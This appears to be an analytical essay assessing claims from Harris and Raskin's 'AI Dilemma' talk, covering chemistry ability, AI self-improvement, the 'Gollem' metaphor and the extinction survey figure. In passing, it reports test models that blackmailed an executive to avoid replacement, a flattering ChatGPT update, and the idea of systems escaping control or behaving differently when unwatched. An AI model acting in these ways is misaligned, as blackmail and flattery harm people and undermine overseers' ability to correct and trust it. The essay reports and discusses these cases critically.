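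Later models have done much better. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (2024) found that GPT models behaved much as people do when inferring what others are thinking, and attributed one weak result to excessive caution about committing to a conclusion. *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (Street, Siy and colleagues, 2026) tested beliefs about beliefs, such as "I think that you believe that she knows". GPT-4 matched adults overall and beat them on sentences with six such layers.

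Researchers still dispute what produces these answers. *Towards properly implementing Theory of Mind in AI systems* (2025) attributes most of the early successes to tests that were already in the training data, although this explanation fits Kosinski's stories less well because they were newly written. *Do large language models have a theory of mind?* (Pang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) calls for the controls that researchers use with animals to rule out simpler explanations, such as learned associations. Raskin was wrong about how capable the 2022 model was, but he correctly predicted that the ability would keep improving. A company worried about manipulation has reason to care about that improvement whether or not the model reasons as a person does.

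### Chemistry and Senator Murphy's tweet

Harris said gollems had "silently taught themselves research-grade chemistry", and that ChatGPT was now better at it than many AI systems built for the purpose. He added, without offering evidence, that this had given more than 100 million people help with making nerve gas.

Harris did not name a study. He may have meant an early 2023 preprint by Kevin Jablonka and colleagues, in which GPT-3 matched or beat specialised machine-learning models at predicting chemical properties when there were few examples to learn from. But the researchers had first trained GPT-3 further on chemistry questions and answers, so if this was his source, the model had not silently taught itself chemistry.

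On 26 March 2023, Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, tweeted that "ChatGPT taught itself to do advanced chemistry". He wrote that nobody had built this in, and that the program "decided to teach itself" and then shared its knowledge with anyone who asked. A source told The Daily Beast that Murphy got the claim from Harris and Raskin's presentation (*This Tweet Is Proof Lawmakers Aren't Ready for the AI Boom*).

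Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, replied that Murphy's description was "dangerously misinformed" and that every sentence was incorrect. In *Thoughts on a Crazy Week in AI News* (2023), she explained that nothing inside ChatGPT decides to do anything, and that its training data contained plenty of text about chemistry. The software engineer Grady Booch also told Murphy he was wrong, though he criticised OpenAI for not disclosing its training data. According to Vice's *For the Love of God, AI Chatbots Can't 'Decide' to Do Anything*, several chemists and other scientists called ChatGPT's grasp of chemistry "superficial and often wrong".

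Murphy answered that he had been using shorthand and knew AI does not learn as a human does. He accused his critics of trying to "bully policymakers away from regulating new technology". Mitchell later wished she had been more polite, but found the accusation strange because she and many of the other critics also wanted tighter rules for AI companies.

The critics were right about the two main errors. ChatGPT did not intend to learn chemistry, and it learned from text that people had written and OpenAI had chosen to use. Harris deserves some of the blame, because "taught themselves" invites this reading, even though he had said that gollems have no goals. But the claim that "every sentence is incorrect" went too far. It was fair to say that nobody had programmed ChatGPT to do chemistry. OpenAI trained it on a vast range of text to predict the next token and then to be a helpful chatbot, and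 it gained skill at chemistry in the process. Even Vice's scornful article accepted that language models can often do tasks for which nobody specifically trained them. That is enough to support Harris's practical point that a company can release a model before anyone has found out everything it can do.

AI companies later began to assess chemistry as a risk before releasing models. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra safeguards to keep it from helping with chemical and other weapons, because it could not rule out that the model needed them. That July OpenAI classed its ChatGPT agent as "High" capability in biology and chemistry, also as a precaution. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

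### "AI makes stronger AI"

Raskin's first example of AI strengthening itself was a model that writes its own training data, keeps whatever improves its performance and repeats the process. He said this would turn exponential progress into a "double exponential".

Harris was probably referring to *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, which Jiaxin Huang and colleagues posted in October 2022. They had a 540-billion-parameter model answer each question many times, kept the answers on which most attempts agreed, and trained the model on those. Its score on school-level maths problems rose from 74.4% to 82.1%. Harris described the model as checking which data raised its test score, but the method selected answers by agreement and did not require knowing which were correct. This keeps costs down, although the model can train on its own mistakes when most of its attempts make the same one. The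 gain of about eight points is substantial, but it does not show that continuing the process would bring further gains.

Raskin's other example was a model that "makes 25% of code 2.5x faster". This matches *Learning Performance-Improving Code Edits*, by Aman Madaan and colleagues, from February 2023. They trained models on edits human programmers had made to speed up their programs, and reported speed-ups of more than 2.5 times for over a quarter of the programs they tested. Those programs were solutions to programming contests, not the software that trains AI. Raskin acknowledged that nobody had yet fully applied the method to AI itself.

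He also suggested that OpenAI had built Whisper, its speech-to-text system, to turn videos and podcasts into training data. This was speculation at the time, but *The New York Times* reported in April 2024 that OpenAI had used Whisper to transcribe more than a million hours of YouTube videos.

He also cited the speed of progress. In 2021, professional forecasters expected AI to reach 52% on a test of competition mathematics within four years, and it passed 50% in less than one. This shows that the forecasters underestimated how fast AI would improve, but it is not evidence that AI was improving itself, because people were doing the research.

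In March 2023, "AI makes stronger AI" was mostly a forecast. It has since started to come true. In May 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a system in which its Gemini models write and refine programs, had made a key calculation in Gemini's training 23% faster, cutting total training time by 1%.

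## The word and the extinction figure in public campaigning

Harris and Raskin wanted to change how the public and lawmakers thought about AI. Few of those people would read the research behind the talk, and they were more likely to remember the name "Gollem" and the figure about human extinction, both of which critics attacked.

### The golem and the monster

In Jewish folklore, a learned or holy man shapes a golem from clay and brings it to life with sacred words or letters. Most golems cannot speak and simply follow orders. In the best-known story, Rabbi Loew of Prague makes one to protect the city's Jews. In some versions, the golem turns violent and he has to take its life away.

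*The Ethical Need for Watermarks in Machine-Generated Language* (Grinbaum and Adomaitis, 2022) retells a medieval legend that suits chatbots better. The prophet Jeremiah makes a golem so perfect that it can talk. It warns him that people will no longer be able to tell the humans God made from the ones Jeremiah made. Jeremiah asks what he should do, and the golem tells him to unmake it. The paper uses the story to argue for a hidden mark in machine-written text, such as letters at fixed intervals that spell "GPT".

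Harris instead used the golem to illustrate an ability that appears without anyone putting it there. The folklore fits this loosely, because a golem's maker intends to bring it to life, and any surprise comes from what it does afterwards. Jeremiah's golem is closer to Raskin's worry about fakes, and Rabbi Loew's is closer to the worry about releasing something its makers can't control.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes about media coverage of technology, objected to the name in a Techdirt article, *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You*. She argued that Harris and Raskin had presented social media's algorithms as an evil monster and were now doing the same with AI. In her view, treating software as a humanlike creature exaggerates what it can do and creates misguided fears. Her most striking evidence, a line about "Armies of Gollem AIs pointed at our brains", does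 not appear in The Singju Post's transcript of the talk. In that transcript, Harris says more mildly that companies can legally point such products at people's brains because the laws date from the 19th century.

Other parts of the transcript support her. Harris had said that gollems were not "agentic", but he also said that a "monster" was increasing its capabilities and might entangle itself with society. Raskin asked how to feed a gollem, and the speakers then showed a clip from *Little Shop of Horrors* in which a man-eating plant demands food. Raskin compared the chatbot that had unsettled a *New York Times* reporter to a "little alien", although he repeated that it was not acting as an agent. Harris compared training a model with human feedback to training a nine-year-old with a dog clicker, and said the child would disobey as soon as the trainer left the room. Among these images of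 living things, a listener could easily forget a one-sentence disclaimer.

*GPTs and other gollems* makes a more technical objection. A social media feed is designed to hold a person's attention so that the company can sell advertisements, and it learns from every click and second of viewing. A language model finishes its main training before people use it, and yesterday's prompts do not affect today's answers. *GPTs and other gollems* therefore compares the model to a screwdriver or a ladder, tools that people can use for purposes their makers never considered. On this view, Harris and Raskin mistook a general tool for another social media feed.

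Harris had partly conceded this in the talk, saying the new AI was "not even optimizing for anything particularly". He attributed the danger to the companies' race to release it, but the slide that gave the monster a goal of its own obscured that point.

The essay contrasted chatbots with social media because it saw them as lacking a like button, memory and advertising. That contrast has also weakened since December 2023. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT flatter its users, and said that training on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. In the same month it let ChatGPT draw on a user's past conversations, and in early 2026 it began testing advertisements.

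A screwdriver is also a poor comparison for the AI agents that companies now sell, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. In tests that Anthropic published in June 2025, models from several companies ran an email account at an invented firm, and many of them blackmailed an executive who was about to replace them. The situation was contrived, but ordinary tools do not behave this way. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, propose the term "agentic tool" for a system that pursues goals with some independence, while people set its objectives and limits. The term, which does not imply human intentions or moral responsibility, describes current agents better than either "monster" or "just a tool". Harris's disclaimer was reasonable for ChatGPT in March 2023, but it is now out of date.

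### Whether human-like language changes people's views

Weiss-Blatt's criticism depends on the assumption that describing software in human terms changes what people believe about it. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested this with 815 Americans, who answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of articles.

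The researchers prepared a packet about language models and another about recommendation systems, each in two versions that gave the same facts in different words. One version said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them". A fifth group of 97 people read unedited articles about catastrophic dangers from AI, including a comparison with nuclear weapons.

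The human-like wording made little difference. The researchers measured 13 outcomes, including whether people blamed the AI for harm, feared losing control of it or expected it to replace doctors. With both technologies combined, the evidence favoured no meaningful effect on 12 of them and was inconclusive on the other. Results for language models alone were less clear. The evidence favoured no effect on seven outcomes, was inconclusive on five and weakly supported an effect on one.

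The articles about danger gave people a more negative view of AI's impact on society, with a Bayes factor of about 147,000, and lowered their confidence in safety testing, with a factor of 37. A Bayes factor compares how likely the data would be with and without an effect. The result on losing control of AI was inconclusive, even though the articles described that kind of danger. Hou and colleagues also report "strong evidence" that this group used more human-like language in their own writing afterwards, but the Bayes factor is only 2.7, which is weak by the usual standards.

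The results suggest that Harris and Raskin's claims about danger, the most alarming of which was the extinction figure, influenced listeners more than the word "Gollem" did. However, none of the packets gave AI a name or called it a monster, and a single reading can't show what years of such language would do.

### Where the extinction figure came from

Harris said that half of AI researchers put the chance of human extinction "from our inability to control AI" at 10% or more. He asked whether anyone would board a plane if half the engineers who built it gave it a 10% chance of crashing. He repeated the figure near the end, and the Center for Humane Technology's video opens with a clip of it.

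The figure comes from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. AI Impacts, a small research group in Berkeley, contacted about 4,300 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and 738 (17%) responded. To keep the survey short, the group gave each person a random selection of the questions, and 162 people answered the one Harris cited. The question was how likely it was that human inability to control future advanced AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10%, so half of them answered 10% or more.

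Harris left out disempowerment, which the survey also counted and which could include a future where everyone survives but humanity permanently loses control of its affairs. His comparison with aircraft engineers was also loose, because the respondents were conference authors from many branches of machine learning, and most had not built the systems he was warning about.

Weiss-Blatt called the claim false. She cited Melanie Mitchell's observation that only 81 people had answered 10% or higher, and said it was quite a stretch to turn them into half of all AI researchers. But a small number of answers is not a serious problem if the people asked are chosen at random. If half of a large group would answer 10% or higher, a random sample of 162 will usually contain about 81 such people. The standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 162), or about 4 percentage points, which gives a margin of error of roughly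 8 points either way. That margin would be almost the same for an even larger group.

Non-response is harder to deal with, because AI Impacts assigned questions at random only among people who took part. The 83% who did not take part might think differently. The true share could range from about 9%, if none of them would have answered 10% or more, to about 91%, if all of them would have. Neither extreme is plausible, but a larger sample with the same response rate would not narrow that range.

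*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) repeated the survey in October 2023 among researchers who had published at six venues. It received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%, and the medians did not change.

| What the question asked about | 2022 answers | 2022 median | 2023 answers | 2023 median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or severe disempowerment from future AI advances | 149 | 5% | 1,321 | 5% |
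| The same, from human inability to control advanced AI | 162 | 10% | 661 | 10% |
| The same as the first, within 100 years | not asked | – | 655 | 5% |

Katja Grace, who led the surveys, explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* why she doubts that worried researchers produced these results by responding more often. The invitation did not mention risk, the organisers offered people $50 to take part, and about 95% of those who began the 2023 survey finished it. People who had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5% across the extinction questions. This is good evidence that activists did not drive the result, but it also means that many of the estimates came from people who had barely considered the subject. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts knew little about the basic ideas of AI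 safety.

The wording of the question is a bigger problem. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route cannot be more likely than extinction from AI in general. Yet the median estimate for it was twice as high. In 2022 AI Impacts suggested that this might be chance, or that a specific story sounds more convincing than a general statement. The much larger 2023 survey found the same gap, which makes chance unlikely. Harris had quoted the wording that produced the higher number. Grace and colleagues also cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of AI's existential risk differed nearly a million-fold depending on how the researchers asked.

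The claim is accurate if it says that about half of the researchers who answered gave at least a 10% chance that losing control of AI would lead to extinction or something comparably bad. In 2023, the share giving 10% or more ranged from 38% to 51%, depending on the version of the question. Weiss-Blatt also objected that no peer-reviewed journal had published the 2022 survey and that AI Impacts' funders were already worried about AI. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* has since published the follow-up, by Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, under the same title. The funding is a reason to check the methods, but it does not show that the answers are wrong.

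The 2023 survey gave less support to the policy Harris and Raskin wanted. About 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. While 35% said slower AI progress would make them most optimistic, 38% said faster progress would. However, 70% wanted society to give safety research more priority.

More recent surveys used different questions and are hard to compare. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reported that only 3% of researchers named extinction as their greatest worry. This does not contradict the earlier results, because someone can think extinction has a 10% chance and still worry more about something happening now. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing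 or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. The people who build these systems have also begun to give estimates of extinction risk in public. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* reported one in September 2026, after a colleague had resigned over similar concerns. An estimate from someone who builds the systems is closer to Harris's image of the aircraft engineer than the 2022 survey was.

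The figure also fitted badly with the rest of the talk. The survey question was about future AI that people cannot control, which is close to the "AGI apocalypse" that Harris said he and Raskin were not there to discuss. They asked for slower public release, which might reduce scams and protect children but would do little about a system that escaped its makers' control inside a laboratory. Someone who took the figure seriously would want limits on building such systems, which Harris and Raskin did not call for in the talk.

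### How the campaign continued

Harris and Raskin took the figure to much larger audiences in March 2023. The presenter Lester Holt said in an NBC interview, transcribed in the Effective Altruism Forum post *Video Link*, that nearly half of researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad outcome like human extinction". This was more accurate than the talk's version because it matches another question from the 2022 survey, about the long-run effect of AI, on which 48% gave at least a 10% chance to the worst outcome (and a quarter gave it no chance). Raskin then described the plane, and Holt replied, "Leave me at the gate!" Holt asked Raskin for his own view of the risk, and Raskin said he didn't know. Harris introduced a new slogan, saying that the race to deploy becomes a "race to recklessness".

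Harris and Raskin also wrote an essay with the historian Yuval Noah Harari for *The New York Times* that opened with the plane analogy. It restored the missing words about disempowerment but described the respondents as more than 700 top academics and researchers behind the leading AI companies. That figure included everyone who took any part in the survey, and AI Impacts had selected them by their conference papers, not their employers. The essay kept "first contact" and "second contact" and called AI an "alien intelligence", but did not use "Gollem".

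The Center for Humane Technology's podcast on myths followed in May. In his April 2025 TED talk, Harris again did not use the word "Gollem". He described a choice between chaos, if everyone gets powerful AI, and dystopia, if a few companies or governments control it. He called for a "narrow path" between them, with responsibility to match the power.

The Singju Post's introductions to three of Harris's later interviews, one from November 2025 and two from April 2026, also omit the word. They summarise his case in terms of a race to AGI, a "race to the bottom" and an "anti-human" future. He may still use the name occasionally, but it no longer seems part of the main message. The comparisons lasted longer, and in April 2026 Harris was still citing *The Day After*, the film about nuclear war. In a 2026 Masters of Scale interview, *The race no one can win*, Raskin said "Nukes don't make better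 nukes, but AI does make better AI", almost exactly as he had in the talk.

Raskin then described AI automating its own improvement until there was an "explosion of intelligence", with a runaway lead for whoever got there first. He had explained this scenario in 2023 only to set it aside. The November 2025 interview also presented the heads of AI companies as privately accepting serious extinction risks. The extinction figure therefore suits the later campaign better than it suited the original talk, because the campaign now covers the development of AGI as well as the release of chatbots.

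### The charge of distraction

People who valued the talk thought it made an urgent problem clear to outsiders. Steve Wozniak introduced Harris and Raskin as people who had mobilised millions about the dangers of technology. Senator Murphy, despite his mistakes about chemistry, drew the conclusion Harris and Raskin wanted: "Something is coming. We aren't ready." Another reason to publicise even rough estimates like those in Grace's survey, according to Grace, is that the survey disproved the common assumption that nobody working in AI was worried about extinction.

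Weiss-Blatt thought such warnings distracted people from real problems, which she listed as deepfakes, bias, cybersecurity, and a lack of transparency and accountability. *GPTs and other gollems* added lost jobs, the concentration of power and errors in medical advice. The criticism is only partly fair to the talk, which spent a long time on cloned voices, hacking and a chatbot that encouraged a child who was being groomed. But Harris gave critics grounds for it when he told the audience that he and Raskin had not been talking about bias, deepfakes or automated jobs, although they had just discussed deepfakes at length.

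Raskin answered that treating such problems one at a time is like playing "whack-a-mole", because the race between companies keeps producing new ones. He said this about social media, but he and Harris applied the same reasoning to AI. It is a good argument for rules that affect every company, such as liability for harm. It works less well for bias, since a company with no competitors could still train a model on biased data.

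Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether warnings of AI catastrophe distract people from present harms in three survey experiments with 10,800 people, published in *PNAS* in 2025. Headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained their greater concern. The AI researchers in the 2023 survey also worried about both, and 86% thought that AI's role in spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. These results are evidence against the idea that fear of extinction displaces other worries. They do not show whether that fear takes up time and money that lawmakers and funders would otherwise have spent on present harms.
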